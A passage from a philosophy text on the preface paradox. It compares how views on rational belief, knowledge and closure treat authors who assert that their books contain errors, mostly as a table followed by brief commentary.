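| Rational beliefs can be inconsistent | Yes | No |
| Rational beliefs must be consistent, and she keeps every sentence | No | Yes |
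| She should believe only what she knows | Dora may, if she can know it | Clara may, if closure holds |
| She may believe what she probably knows | Yes, if she has better grounds than a calculation | No |
| Knowledge can be unreasonable | Yes | No, even if she knows it |
| What she may believe depends on the question | Yes, if the question is whether there are any errors | No |

The weaker statement "There are almost certainly errors in this book" is acceptable on most of these views, including Smith's, although he forbids saying outright that there are errors. Pollock would object, since he puts the probability of an error at zero. Williamson would also object in Clara's case, though he would let her write that she probably does not know that the book is free of errors.

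Dutant and Littlejohn's rule also explains why Hong's modest preface sounds bizarre once "know" replaces "believe". Under their rule, it can be rational to believe each sentence of a book without it being rational to believe the whole book. But if closure holds, an author who knows each sentence also knows the whole book.
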